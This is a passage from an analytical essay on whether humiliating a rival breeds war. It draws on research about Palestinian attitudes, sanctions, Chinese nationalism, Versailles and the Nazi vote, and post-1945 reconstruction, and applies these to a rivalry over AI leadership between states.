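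*Humiliation and the Inertia Effect* (Ginges and Atran, 2008) found that Palestinians who felt most humiliated by the Israeli occupation had about 40% lower odds of naming "joy" as their first reaction to suicide attacks against Israelis. The study surveyed 1,264 Muslim Palestinian adults in late 2005, half of whom named joy first. It also asked them to choose the two words that best described their feelings about seven aspects of the occupation, such as checkpoints and demolished homes.

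Because this was only a correlation, Ginges and Atran ran an experiment with 720 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with the militant groups Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They reminded half the students of people standing in line at Israeli checkpoints before asking about suicide attacks, and asked the other half about the attacks first. The reminder again lowered the odds of reporting joy at the attacks by about 40% among students who found checkpoints humiliating, but had no effect on the others.

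The students also judged possible peace deals. In one, Palestinians would recognise the legitimacy of the Jewish state and get their own state in 99% of the West Bank and Gaza. Students who felt humiliated by the deal expected the share of Palestinians voting for it to be about 14 percentage points lower than other students did, but they did not expect more violence against it. Adding money made no difference. Adding an Israeli apology and recognition of a Palestinian state made students less likely to feel humiliated and raised the share they expected to vote for the deal by about five points. A different symbolic concession, attached to a deal over Jerusalem, had no reliable effect.

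Ginges and Atran call this pattern an inertia effect, in which humiliated people become less willing both to fight and to compromise. The evidence that they become less willing to fight has limits. Feeling joy at an attack is different from being willing to take part in one, and humiliation had no effect on how many people felt pride. People also had to choose between humiliation and words such as "anger" and "revenge", so those who scored high on humiliation may just have been less angry. Ginges and Atran suggest that the effect could also reverse, making humiliated people more violent than before, if a charismatic leader or ideology later gave them a sense of power. That would fit Barnhart's finding that humiliated states recover before they attack.

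Power may also explain why the American and Palestinian results differ. Barnhart's respondents were citizens of a superpower that could easily act on their anger, while the Palestinians lived under occupation. Citizens of a great power that has fallen behind in AI are more like the Americans. McCauley (2017), in *Toward a Psychology of Humiliation in Asymmetric Conflict*, warns that research on humiliation has barely begun and that it isn't clear whether people experience an insult to their nation in the same way as an insult to themselves.

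The finding about money has more support. Sheikh, Ginges and Atran report in *Sacred values in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict* that when people hold a value sacred, meaning they refuse to trade it for money or goods, offering them material incentives to compromise on it often increases outrage and support for violence. The two papers share authors and concern the same conflict, so they are not fully independent. But they suggest that an AI-leading state could make matters worse by offering a rival money or computing power in exchange for something its people regard as sacred. Many Chinese people might regard Taiwan that way, though few people regard access to a particular chip as sacred.

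### Do sanctions turn people against the sender or their own government?

Governments that impose sanctions often hope that people in the target country will blame their own leaders. Critics expect people to rally round the flag instead, because leaders can blame the sanctions for every economic problem. PONARS Eurasia's *Economic Sanctions and Public Opinion* notes that evidence for this claim is hard to find, since many countries under sanctions have no reliable polling.

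Israel has reliable polling, and its citizens have faced the threat of sanctions over the West Bank. In *How Sanctions Affect Public Opinion in Target Countries*, Grossman, Manekin and Margalit studied how Israelis reacted in 2015 when the European Union required labels on goods from Israeli settlements there. Support for hardline policies rose, and so did hostility towards Europe. The labels cost Israel very little, so this is a rare example of resentment with almost no material loss. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked Israelis to imagine different sanctions imposed by different parties. Participants became more willing to make concessions only in response to a complete boycott by a close ally, which was very unlikely to happen.

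Timothy Frye found a weaker reaction in Russia. In two surveys for *Economic Sanctions and Public Opinion*, he gave Russians information about Western sanctions. The information made people think worse of the countries imposing the sanctions, but it did not rally them round their own government, and some groups became less supportive of it. Respondents reacted more strongly to Russia's annexation of Crimea, the reason for the sanctions, than to the sanctions themselves. Frye's evidence suggests that the annexation explains the rise in President Putin's approval rating above 80% in 2014 better than the sanctions do.

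Russians had already heard a lot about the sanctions, so a reminder in a survey may have changed few minds. Some may also have been afraid to criticise their government. Even so, people in both countries became more hostile to the country imposing sanctions. The two countries differed in whether this hostility helped the government at home. It might also help a government by reducing sympathy for protests against it. A dissertation by Liou found that information about sanctions had this effect in target countries, partly because people there saw the sanctioning country as a threat.

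These studies show that sanctions can create resentment abroad, which is only the first step toward an attack. None of them measured whether people wanted a war.

### China's century of humiliation

The Chinese government teaches that foreign powers humiliated China for a century, from the First Opium War with Britain, which began in 1839, until the Communists took power in 1949. During that time China lost Hong Kong, Taiwan and other territory, paid large indemnities and suffered a brutal Japanese invasion. These events would anger people in any country, but the story that connects them developed over time. *Never Forget National Humiliation* (Zheng Wang, 2012) traces the popular use of its title phrase to 1915, more than 70 years after the First Opium War, when Japan made demands that would have given it great control over China.

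The story later went out of favour under Mao Zedong, when schools taught history mainly as a class struggle that the Communists had won. After the Tiananmen protests of 1989, the party needed a new way to win young people's loyalty, and in the early 1990s it began a campaign of patriotic education. Textbooks, museums and monuments now gave more attention to what foreigners had done to China. Wang argues that this campaign shaped how a generation of Chinese people understood the world.

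A common Chinese saying, "the backward get beaten", sums up the official lesson of these events. Britain won the First Opium War partly because it had steamships and better guns. Someone who learned that lesson at school will easily see American chip controls as another attempt to keep China backward, whatever reason Washington gives for them.

It is less clear that China has become more nationalistic. In *Is Chinese Nationalism Rising?* (2017), Alastair Iain Johnston used surveys of Beijing residents from 1998 to 2015 and found that most measures of nationalism had been flat or falling since about 2009. Younger people were less nationalistic than older ones. But the surveys covered only Beijing and ended before the trade war and the chip controls. In 2019, Jessica Chen Weiss compared five other surveys and found that Chinese people were more hawkish than dovish on foreign policy. Younger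 people seemed more hawkish than their elders, even if they did not identify more strongly with the nation.

Weiss has also studied how far this opinion limits the government. *Powerful Patriots* (2014) describes how Beijing allowed large protests in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but prevented them in 2001, after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter. She argues that Beijing allows protests when it wants to show resolve, since giving way becomes harder once people are on the streets. Public anger can therefore make it harder for the government to back down, but the government has often decided whether to let that happen.

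Words may satisfy much of the public demand. In experiments Weiss and Allan Dafoe published in 2019, Chinese respondents disapproved when their government made an explicit threat to use force and then did nothing. But they approved of vague threats, even empty ones. They also approved more of the government's restraint when it reminded them of past foreign injustice or said China would succeed in the future. A leader can therefore use the memory of humiliation to justify patience as well as aggression.

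Published surveys have rarely asked Chinese people about the chip controls, so it is hard to know how many feel humiliated by them. One clue comes from August 2023, when Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with an unexpectedly advanced Chinese-made chip. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, was visiting China at the time, and Chinese social media users celebrated with mock advertisements that presented her as Huawei's brand ambassador. These posts are a small and unrepresentative sample of opinion, but they fit Barnhart's view that a technological success can restore pride. They also suggest that resentment of the controls may fall if China catches up and rise if new controls stop it from catching up.

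### Was AlphaGo a national shock?

China may already have had one humiliating experience with American AI. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's British laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at go, a board game invented in China. More than 280 million people in China watched, according to a commentary from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, China's best player. Less than two months later, the Chinese government published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

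The commentary argues that AlphaGo's victories set off an "AI fever" in China, though it says the excitement did not quite match the American reaction to the Soviet Union's 1957 launch of Sputnik, the first satellite. It says the government banned live coverage of Ke's match to avoid a national humiliation. But the only evidence it offers for AlphaGo's influence is the order of events. A national strategy usually takes longer than two months to write, and China had named AI as a priority in its internet policy in 2015, before either match. The ban may have had more to do with Google, whose search engine China blocks.

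Lee's defeat in 2016 is a more plausible influence. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told the *New York Times* in 2017 that his loss had made a deep impression on Chinese politicians and helped bring new money into AI. The match probably made an existing policy more urgent.

AlphaGo's victories are poor evidence that falling behind in AI makes a country aggressive, even if they shocked China. Lee Sedol was South Korean, and China's Ke Jie lost a fair contest he had agreed to play. Chinese people could feel that their country was behind without feeling that anyone had wronged it. China responded by spending more on research, as the United States did after Sputnik. A chip ban is different because it takes away some of the means to catch up and gives people someone to blame.

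### Is grievance only a pretext?

Leaders often have good reasons to exaggerate their grievances. Joseph Parent, another reviewer in the roundtable by Rathbun and colleagues, warns against taking their talk of humiliation at face value, because calling something humiliating helps to justify an extreme response. Every country also has people who say it has been humiliated and deserves revenge. A historian looking back from a war will therefore always find such people, whether or not they had any influence.

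Even a private statement can be hard to interpret. In July 1914 Sergei Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, told other ministers that Russia would fall to second place among the powers if it failed to protect Serbia. Renshon takes this as evidence that Russia was fighting mainly for status. In a roundtable with colleagues, Jack Levy says he thinks Russian leaders instead feared that giving way would make them look weak and shift the balance of power against them. When Sazonov reported to the tsar the next day, he said little about status and warned that Austria would dominate the Balkans.

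Some leaders have manufactured insults. In 1870 the Prussian leader Otto von Bismarck, who wanted a war with France, edited a telegram to make a polite exchange between the Prussian king and the French ambassador look like a snub. France declared war within days. Bismarck was using honour as a pretext, but his trick worked only because many French people cared about their country's honour. Even if a leader's grievance is insincere, the public's may be real, so treating a rival with more respect could make it harder for such a leader to win support.

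Many humiliated states never take revenge. Denmark lost about a third of its territory to Prussia and Austria in 1864, but it was far too weak to win a second war and turned to developing the land it had left. Even a strong state can decide to stop competing for status. Germany wanted recognition as a world power before the First World War, but it gave up its naval race with Britain in 1911–12 because it could not win and needed the money for its army. Masterson criticizes Barnhart's case studies for including only cases that ended in conflict, which leaves out examples like these.

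Ambition seems to have caused more wars than humiliation. *The Past and Future of War* finds that the most aggressive states have been rising powers that wanted recognition as great powers and leading powers that wanted to dominate all others. In *Why Nations Fight* (2010), Richard Ned Lebow attributes most major wars since 1648 to the pursuit of standing and only about a tenth to revenge. China today resembles both a rising power and a humiliated one, so better treatment might reduce its grievances without reducing its ambitions.

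The leading state may also act on pride. McCauley expects strong countries to feel humiliated when someone attacks them and they cannot identify or reach the attacker. Untraceable sabotage of an American data centre would put Washington in that position. It might then retaliate against the most likely suspect before it had proof, because doing nothing would feel like a second humiliation.

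## Did the Versailles settlement cause the Second World War?

People who warn against humiliating a rival usually point to Germany after 1918. There is some truth in each part of the familiar account, in which the victors imposed a vindictive peace, embittered Germans turned to Hitler, and Hitler started a war of revenge. But the Nazis were still a fringe party nine years after the treaty, and by 1939, when Germany went to war, its former enemies had dropped or stopped enforcing most of the terms that Germans resented.

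### The terms of 1919

Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles on 28 June 1919. It gave up about 13% of its European territory, a tenth of its people and all its colonies. Alsace-Lorraine went to France, and Poland received a strip of land that separated East Prussia from the rest of Germany. The treaty limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft. It also barred German troops from the Rhineland, the region bordering France and Belgium, and let Allied troops occupy it for up to 15 years. The victors left Germany out of the League of Nations until 1926.

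Article 231 caused the most lasting offence. It held Germany and its allies responsible for the damage from a war that their "aggression" had imposed on the victors. Marks (1978) points out in *The Myths of Reparations* that the article never mentions guilt and was meant to give reparations a legal basis. The treaties with Austria and Hungary contained nearly the same clause, and neither country read it as a verdict of guilt. German politicians nevertheless spent years denouncing the "war guilt" clause, and convinced many people who had never read it.

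They had some basis for this, since the article did call Germany an aggressor. But most Germans believed they had fought in self-defence. Their army was still on foreign soil when the fighting stopped, and the Allies had not conquered the country as they would in 1945. The defeat and the blame therefore seemed undeserved, and in Barnhart's account this distinguishes humiliation from shame.

### What the victors demanded and what they got

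In April 1921 an Allied commission set reparations at 132 billion gold marks, about $33 billion at the time. The economist Thies puts this at about twice Germany's annual GDP. The 5 billion francs that Germany demanded from France after winning the war of 1870–71 came to about a quarter of French GDP.

The Allies never expected to collect the full amount. A payment schedule in May 1921 divided the debt into three sets of bonds. The Allies thought Germany could pay the A and B bonds, which were worth 50 billion marks together. The C bonds made up most of the remainder, and Marks argues that they were meant mainly to mislead voters in the victorious countries, who had been promised far more. In the end Germany paid about 20.6 billion marks. Nearly 8 billion of that came before the schedule began, mostly as credit for state property such as railways and mines in the territory it had lost.

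This served the victors poorly, because Germans resented the full claim of 132 billion marks, while the victors received less than a sixth of it. Britain also caused resentment by insisting that the claim count war widows' pensions. Counting them gave Britain a larger share of the payments without increasing Germany's debt, but Germans saw it as another charge.

### Could Germany have paid?

John Maynard Keynes, who had resigned from the British delegation in Paris, gave the most influential answer in *The Economic Consequences of the Peace* (1919). He thought Germany could pay at most £2 billion, or about 40 billion gold marks, and that trying to extract more would impoverish central Europe and lead to a war of revenge. The Allies actually expected to receive 50 billion marks, which was much closer to Keynes's maximum than to the headline figure.

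Étienne Mantoux, a French economist, attacked Keynes in *The Carthaginian Peace* (1946). Keynes had expected German steel production to fall, but it recovered. He had thought 2 billion marks a year was too much for Germany to pay, yet Hitler's government spent about seven times that on rearmament each year between 1933 and 1939. Stephen Schuker added in *American "Reparations" to Germany* (1988) that Germany borrowed more abroad, much of it from American investors, than it paid in reparations, and then defaulted on much of the debt.

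The comparison with rearmament weakens Keynes's argument less than it seems to, because a government can pay its own soldiers and factories in its own currency. To pay reparations, Germany needed gold or foreign money, which it had to borrow or earn by exporting more than it imported. Allied experts took this problem seriously in 1924. One of them, Josiah Stamp, estimated that taxing Germans as heavily as people in the victorious countries would give the government a surplus of more than 4 billion marks a year, but he thought Germany could convert far less than that into foreign currency. Marks thinks people have greatly exaggerated the problem. She notes that when Germany made its one large cash payment, in 1921, it weakened the mark by choosing to sell huge amounts of paper money for foreign currency.

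She also rejects the popular belief that reparations caused the hyperinflation of 1923. Prices had been rising since the war, and they rose fastest when Germany was paying little. In the late 1920s it paid the most and had the least inflation. Government records show that German leaders put off tax and currency reform in 1922 and 1923, hoping to get their debt reduced. Reparations may still have contributed, because the prospect of future payments can also weaken a currency. But the timing suggests that much of the damage came from German policy.

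Germany could probably have paid considerably more than it did, though not 132 billion marks. Its governments had little desire to, since any party that raised taxes to pay the victors would have lost votes. In *Reparations Reconsidered* (1969), Marks called the 1921 schedule a "tremendous German victory". If so, few Germans could have known it, because the Allies were hiding the real, lower figure from their own voters.

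### Too harsh, or too weak?

A third group of critics thinks the treaty was harsh enough to anger Germany but did not weaken it enough to keep the peace. The French writer Jacques Bainville complained in 1920 that the peace was too mild for its harshness. Germany still had over 60 million people to France's 40 million, and most of its industry had survived the war. It now faced several small, new states in the east instead of the Russian and Austro-Hungarian empires. Its long-run strategic position was arguably better than in 1914.

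Keeping Germany weak therefore required the victors to enforce the treaty together for decades, and they disagreed almost at once. Britain wanted German customers back, while France wanted coal, money and security. By January 1923 Germany had fallen short on its coal deliveries in 34 of 36 months. France and Belgium then sent troops into the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, over British objections. Germans responded with strikes and passive resistance, which their government financed by printing money.

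Marks argues that the occupation made a profit of about 900 million marks, but that France lost the political contest. Its currency was falling and it needed American loans. Under the Dawes Plan of 1924, which reduced Germany's yearly payments, France had to leave the Ruhr and accept terms that made future sanctions against Germany nearly impossible. In 1929 it also gave up its demand for permanent inspections of the Rhineland, and the last foreign troops left in June 1930, five years early.

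The victors stopped enforcing the Versailles settlement, so defenders of exclusion could fairly say that it was never a proper test of their policy. But the victors stopped for reasons that would apply to many attempts to hold a rival down. Enforcement was expensive, the allies had different interests, and their businesses wanted to trade with Germany. A leading state that excludes a rival for a few years and then gives up may leave that rival resentful but not permanently weakened.

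### When did Germans turn to the Nazis?

Hitler's party did best in elections after the treaty's terms had begun to ease. If the treaty had been the main reason Germans voted for him, his support should have been highest when the terms were heaviest.

| Election | Nazi vote | Burden of the treaty | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | 2.6% | Rising reparations, and foreign troops in the Rhineland | Output near its peak, 1.4 million unemployed in the year |
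| September 1930 | 18.3% | Smaller payments, and the last foreign troops gone since June | Recession, with the first emergency tax rises and spending cuts in July |
| July 1932 | 37.3% | No payments for a year, and an agreement three weeks earlier that in effect ended them | 5.6 million unemployed in the year |
| November 1932 | 33.1% | No payments | Some government stimulus and early signs of recovery |

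Nearly every German party had opposed the treaty since 1919, so opposing it did not set the Nazis apart. Something else must explain why so many voters switched to them after 1928, and the economic slump is the obvious candidate.

The 1930 election is harder to explain this way. According to Marks, Germany was then in a recession rather than a depression, and foreign policy dominated the campaign. In December 1929, nationalists had forced a referendum on the Young Plan, a new reparations schedule that cut yearly payments but stretched them over 59 years. Hitler campaigned beside richer and more respectable politicians, which brought him national attention and money. The referendum failed, but 5.8 million people voted against the plan. The economist Peter Temin instead reads the 1930 result as a rejection of the government's first round of austerity, which included tax rises. Either could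 be right, because voters who disliked both the Young Plan and the austerity could cast only one vote.

The pattern also fits only partly with Barnhart's finding that humiliated states recover their strength before they act. Germany did rearm before it turned to military aggression. But its voters turned to the Nazis while the country was getting poorer and weaker, which looks more like desperation than returning confidence.

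### Separating hardship from humiliation

Economists have tried to isolate the effects of hardship by comparing different parts of Germany. *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021) uses results from about 100 cities and 1,000 districts in the four elections from 1930 to 1933. Heinrich Brüning, chancellor from 1930 to 1932, cut spending and raised taxes by emergency decree. Where these measures were one standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread between places) harsher, the Nazi vote was higher by a quarter to a half of a standard deviation.

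Cities might have cut more because they were already in worse trouble, which could itself have won votes for the Nazis. The researchers therefore looked at how much each city had depended on national government funding in 1929. The most dependent cities lost the most when Berlin cut its transfers, whatever their local politics. The researchers also compared neighbouring districts on opposite sides of state borders, which had similar economies but different budgets. Both methods gave similar results. Cuts to health and welfare had the largest effect, and the Nazis also gained more where death rates rose.

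The failure of a single bank had a similar effect. *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization* (Doerr, Gissler and colleagues, 2022) found that exposure to Danatbank, Germany's second-largest bank, which collapsed in July 1931, added up to 2.9 percentage points to the Nazi vote between September 1930 and July 1932, about 15% of the party's average gain. Incomes in cities tied to the bank fell 7.8 points more than the average fall of 14 points. Before the crash, these cities had been no more inclined to vote Nazi than others.

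In towns with a history of antisemitism, the effect was about 6 points. Danatbank's head, Jakob Goldschmidt, was Jewish, and the Nazis used the crash as evidence for their claim that Jews controlled German finance. Another large bank, Dresdner Bank, failed at the same time and did similar economic damage, but did not produce the same surge in Nazi votes. Doerr and colleagues conclude that the Nazis gained most where hardship coincided with an existing prejudice. If they are right, much of the anger over the crash was directed at a minority within Germany rather than at the countries that wrote the treaty.

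However, neither study could have detected an effect of national humiliation. The treaty applied to all of Germany, so it cannot explain why one city voted differently from another, and comparing cities will miss its effect even if it changed millions of votes. These studies show that hardship helped the Nazis, but not how well the Nazis would have done in an equally poor Germany with no grievance over Versailles.

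*Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s* (de Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke, 2013) examined 171 elections in 28 countries between the wars. Before 1929, the vote for fascist and similar parties was almost the same in countries that had lost the First World War as in those that had won or stayed neutral. After 1929, it rose by more than 8 percentage points in the losing countries, even leaving out Germany, and by 2.5 points in the others.

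This is the best statistical evidence that the legacy of defeat mattered, and it suggests that defeat made countries vulnerable to a later shock rather than extreme from the start. But only a few countries had lost the war, and they differed from the others in many ways. Most were new democracies, for example, and the far right gained less than 1.5 points in countries that had been democratic before 1914. Losing a war also brings debt, bereavement and many angry veterans, all of which could radicalise a country even after a generous peace.

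de Bromhead and colleagues also estimated how much a slump as deep as Germany's would normally add to the far-right vote. Their answer was between 4.7 and 7.8 points. Germany's far-right vote rose by 40 points between 1928 and 1932, or by 19 if other nationalist parties count as extreme throughout. The slump alone therefore leaves most of the rise unexplained. Humiliation may account for some of the rest, but so may Germany's voting system, which made it easy for small parties to enter parliament, and the Nazis' skill at campaigning.

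The treaty also contributed to the hardship. Brüning kept cutting partly because he hoped that visible suffering would persuade the victors to end reparations. When Danatbank failed, disputes between France and Germany, including one over reparations, hindered foreign help for the German central bank. Reparations thus gave the French and German governments reasons to handle the economic crisis of the early 1930s badly, and the resulting harm had little to do with the size of the payments or with wounded pride.

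### From Hitler's votes to Hitler's war

People who voted for the Nazis did not necessarily want war, and votes alone did not make Hitler chancellor. He never won a majority in a free election, and his party had recently lost votes when President Hindenburg appointed him in January 1933. Conservative politicians had persuaded Hindenburg that they could control Hitler.

Once in power, Hitler wanted much more than to undo Versailles. In *Mein Kampf* he had dismissed a return to the borders of 1914 as absurdly modest and called for land in the east, mainly at Russia's expense. The historian A. J. P. Taylor argued in *The Origins of the Second World War* (1961) that Hitler was an opportunist with much the same foreign-policy aims as earlier German leaders. Most historians now reject that view, but Taylor was right that many Germans who were not Nazis also wanted land back from Poland, so a different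 nationalist government might have fought a smaller war for it.

Germany's main allies, Italy and Japan, are a further problem for the familiar account because they were among the victors of 1918. Both felt that the peace had cheated them of gains or respect, but neither had suffered terms anything like those imposed on Germany. Harsh treatment was evidently not necessary to produce an aggressive government.

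### Why later concessions failed

Democratic German governments won concessions from the victors, mostly after long bargaining, including lower reparations, a seat in the League and an early end to the Allied occupation of the Rhineland. Reparations in effect ended at the Lausanne conference in July 1932, but Chancellor Brüning had fallen from power six weeks earlier and got no credit for it. The Nazis won 37.3% of the vote in the election later that month. Germans seem to have regarded each concession as overdue, so they had little reason to reward the politicians who had obtained it.

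Hitler gained larger concessions by threatening force or simply acting. In March 1936 he sent troops into the Rhineland, and France and Britain did nothing to stop him. He reportedly admitted later that his army would have had to withdraw if the French had marched. In March 1938 he annexed Austria. That September, at Munich, Britain and France agreed that he could have the Sudetenland, the part of Czechoslovakia where about three million German speakers lived. He had called it his last territorial demand in Europe. Six months later he occupied Prague, and on 1 September 1939 he invaded Poland.

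Appeasement, the policy of meeting Hitler's demands to avoid war, rested on the belief that his grievances were limited. The policy might have worked if he had wanted only to recover what Germany had lost. But he wanted to conquer eastern Europe, and no concession that Britain could tolerate would have satisfied him. Hitler was not much interested in money either. In July 1939 a British trade minister suggested to a German official that Germany might receive a large loan if it disarmed, but nothing came of it.

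The concessions also made Germany more dangerous. German troops in the Rhineland made it harder for France to defend its eastern allies by invading Germany. The Sudetenland contained Czechoslovakia's border fortifications, and without them the rest of the country was almost defenceless. When Germany took Prague, it gained a major arms industry and hundreds of tanks, many of which it used against France in 1940. In the bargaining model, giving a rival a share of this year's gains can keep the peace as long as the share doesn't make the rival much stronger next year. Cutting reparations or giving Germany a League seat came closer to meeting that condition than giving it the Sudetenland did.

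Some historians defend the Munich Agreement because it gave Britain another year to build fighters and radar stations. Germany was also rearming during that year, so historians disagree about which side gained more from the delay.

The Nazi vote fell from 6.5% in May 1924 to 2.6% in 1928, while Germany got easier reparations payments and joined the League. The economy also recovered in those years, so we cannot tell from the vote whether better treatment or the recovery calmed German voters, or whether the victors should have been generous earlier.

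Until March 1939, almost everything Hitler had demanded fit a wish to undo Versailles and unite German speakers. Prague had few Germans, so when he occupied it, he showed that he wanted more. British opinion turned against him, and within weeks Britain had promised to defend Poland. Offering a rival what it claims to want can reveal whether its grievance is genuine, but Britain and France found out only after giving away Czechoslovakia's defences. An AI-leading state unsure of a rival's aims would do better to start with concessions that the rival cannot easily put to military use.

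## Why did Germany and Japan not seek revenge after 1945?

Germany suffered a far heavier defeat in 1945 than in 1918, and Japan lost its whole empire, yet neither has fought a war of revenge. The United States punished both countries for about two years before rebuilding them, although the usual explanation for the peace is that it had learned from Versailles and rebuilt its enemies instead of punishing them. Several other things that could have kept the peace happened at the same time as the rebuilding.

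### A harsh start

In September 1944 Henry Morgenthau, the US Treasury secretary, proposed breaking up Germany, removing its heavy industry and leaving its people to live mainly by farming. President Roosevelt and Winston Churchill briefly endorsed the plan, but Roosevelt backed away after newspapers attacked it. The plan still influenced JCS 1067, the directive that guided the American occupation from the spring of 1945. Under the directive, commanders were to treat Germany as a defeated enemy and do little for its economy beyond preventing disease and unrest. In March 1946 the occupying powers agreed to hold German industry to roughly half its 1938 level and to take surplus factories as reparations.

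The terms were harsher than those of 1919 in other ways too. Germany lost about a quarter of the land it had held in 1937, and about 12 million ethnic Germans fled or were expelled from eastern Europe. The Allies occupied the whole country and tried and hanged some of its leaders.

General Douglas MacArthur, who ran the occupation of Japan, had orders not to take responsibility for rebuilding its economy. In late 1945, an American mission recommended transferring much of Japan's heavy industry to the countries it had invaded. The occupiers also barred about 200,000 people from public life and began to break up the zaibatsu, the family-owned conglomerates that dominated Japanese business.

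### Why the policy changed

Punishment was expensive because the occupiers had to feed people whose factories stood idle. In 1947, industry in the western zones of Germany produced only about a third as much as in 1938, and neighbouring countries needed German coal and machinery to recover. American officials also feared that economic hardship would bring communists to power in France and Italy.

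In July 1947 Washington replaced JCS 1067 with a directive that treated a productive Germany as necessary for a prosperous Europe. The next year, as communists gained ground in China's civil war, it made economic recovery the main aim of the occupation of Japan. The United States stopped taking reparations from Japan in 1949. The dismantling of West German factories continued on a smaller scale until about 1951.

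The Soviet threat was therefore one of the main causes of American generosity. In *The Marshall Plan*, a survey of research on the programme, Crafts (2011) considers it inconceivable that Congress would have funded so much aid without the Cold War. This limits how far the case applies to AI. The United States rebuilt two former enemies partly to strengthen its side against the Soviet Union, and an AI leader would have no such reason to build up its own main rival.

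### What the United States offered

The Marshall Plan ran from 1948 to 1951. According to the US National Archives, Congress appropriated $13.3 billion for it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Marshall Plan* values the aid at roughly $180 billion in today's money. The aid averaged about 2% of the recipients' GDP a year, but only 1.5% in West Germany. Britain received more than twice as much as West Germany.

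Most of the aid arrived as goods, such as food, cotton and fuel. Each government paid their value, in its own currency, into a "counterpart fund", and needed American approval to spend the money. West Germany spent most of its fund on production, including factories and power stations, while Britain used 97% of its fund to reduce its national debt. Recipients also signed treaties committing them to stable finances and freer trade. The treaties required them to treat West German goods as favourably as goods from their most favoured trading partners, which reopened markets that many of Germany's recent victims might have preferred to keep closed.

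A shortage of usable money also hindered trade. European currencies were not freely convertible, so a country could not use what it earned in Belgium to pay for imports from Germany. Trade between each pair of countries had to roughly balance. From 1950 the European Payments Union, which American aid helped finance, let members offset a deficit with one country against a surplus with another. By 1958 trade within western Europe was 2.3 times its 1950 level.

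France had reason to fear a German recovery, and it responded with the European Coal and Steel Community, which began work in 1952. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg placed their coal and steel industries under a common authority. Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, said this would make war between France and Germany "materially impossible". That was an exaggeration, but the arrangement eased a commitment problem. France no longer had to trust Germany's promises about how it would use its steel, because a shared institution could monitor German mills. Unlike the Versailles inspections, which had applied only to Germany, these rules also bound France, so Germans could accept them without accepting a lower rank.

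Debt was another danger left over from the 1920s. The London Debt Agreement of 1953 cut the total of West Germany's pre-war debts and its debts for post-war aid by about half. The economic historian Timothy Guinnane explains on VoxEU that the United States reduced its claim for post-war aid from $3.2 billion to $1.2 billion. The $2 billion it gave up was small beside the $50.4 billion it spent on defence that year. The deal involved pressure as well as generosity, because the three western occupiers made full sovereignty for West Germany depend partly on a settlement.

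Guinnane (2004), in *Financial Vergangenheitsbewältigung* (roughly, "coming to terms with the financial past"), compares the London debt agreement with the reparations of the 1920s. German leaders in the 1920s believed that if they paid, the victors would ask for more, so they had little reason to try. The London negotiators fixed the amount and linked some payments to export earnings, which gave creditors a reason to let Germany export. They also postponed some of the debt until Germany reunited, an event largely outside its government's control. In 1990 Germany issued bonds to pay that part.

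Japan received about $2 billion in American aid outside the Marshall Plan, followed by a surge of American orders during the Korean War. Access to markets probably mattered more in the long run. Washington sponsored Japan's entry into the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main international trade pact, in 1955. Britain, France and a dozen other countries refused to give Japan normal terms under the pact, but by 1960 the United States was buying over a quarter of Japan's exports. Japan could now use its export earnings to buy the oil it had lacked in 1941, with the American navy protecting its trade.

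### How much did the aid matter?

Alan Milward argued in *The Reconstruction of Western Europe* (1984) that the Marshall Plan's direct effect on growth was small. Crafts calculated an upper limit for this effect by supposing that a country received aid worth 2% of its GDP each year and invested all of it. A country's capital, such as machines and buildings, was typically worth about two years of GDP, so the aid would add 1% to its capital each year. That would raise output by about 0.35%, the most the aid could add to growth in a year. In practice, only 12% of the shipments were machinery and vehicles, though aid that paid for food could free other money for investment. Barry Eichengreen and Marc Uzan estimated the actual effect at 0.3 percentage points a year.

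By the same calculation, aid added at most about a quarter of a percentage point a year to West Germany's growth. The country's output more than doubled between 1950 and 1960, growing by an average of over 7% a year. Aid may have mattered more than this calculation suggests if it relieved particular shortages, such as the lack of raw cotton for German mills, but it cannot directly explain most of the boom.

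Bradford DeLong and Eichengreen argued in 1993 that the Marshall Plan worked mainly through its conditions. They thought it helped governments control inflation, free their markets and broker deals in which workers accepted modest wages while firms invested more. Crafts agrees that these indirect effects were probably larger than the direct ones but finds them hard to measure. The United States could not always enforce its conditions, because it could not risk bringing down friendly governments in France and Italy, and it made no serious attempt to stop Britain from nationalising industries. Countries could also adopt similar policies without the plan. Spain, which was left out, opened its economy in 1959 and then grew faster.

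Research on the debt agreement is thinner. *The economic consequences of the 1953 London Debt Agreement* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2019) estimates that West German government spending might have been 17% lower without debt relief. It uses synthetic control, which combines data from other cases to estimate what would have happened without a policy. Social spending rose faster than other kinds after the agreement, which matters because, of all spending cuts, those to health and welfare had helped the Nazis most in the early 1930s. But the estimate cannot be checked against a West Germany without debt relief, and the country's economy was already growing fast before 1953. Guinnane thinks that, in hindsight, the agreement may have been more generous than it needed to be.

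These studies measure growth and spending, not whether Germans and Japanese wanted revenge. Crediting American generosity with the peace would also require evidence that prosperity made them less willing to fight, and that nothing else would have stopped them from fighting.

### What else could have kept the peace?

| Explanation | How it could have prevented revenge | A case that helps to test it |
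|---|---|---|
| Total defeat | Nobody could plausibly claim that the army had not lost | Germany in 1918, though it differed in many other ways |
| Occupation | Foreign troops could prevent rearmament and remove hostile leaders | East Germany, which the Soviet Union occupied and treated harshly |
| Division of Germany | Neither half was strong enough to fight alone | Japan, which stayed whole, and Germany since 1990 |
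| New constitutions | Voters could remove warlike leaders, and Japan's constitution renounced war | Germany in the 1920s, which also had a democratic constitution |
| American bases | They protected the country and made an independent war very difficult | Austria, which foreign troops left in 1955 |
| The Soviet threat | American protection was worth more than revenge on America | Germany and Japan after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 |
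| Nuclear weapons | A war of revenge could have meant annihilation | None, since American and later Soviet weapons were present throughout |

In the first few years after 1945, Germany and Japan could not have started a war, whatever their people felt, because they had no armies. Japan had no armed forces until it set up a police reserve in 1950, and West Germany had none until 1955, when it joined NATO.

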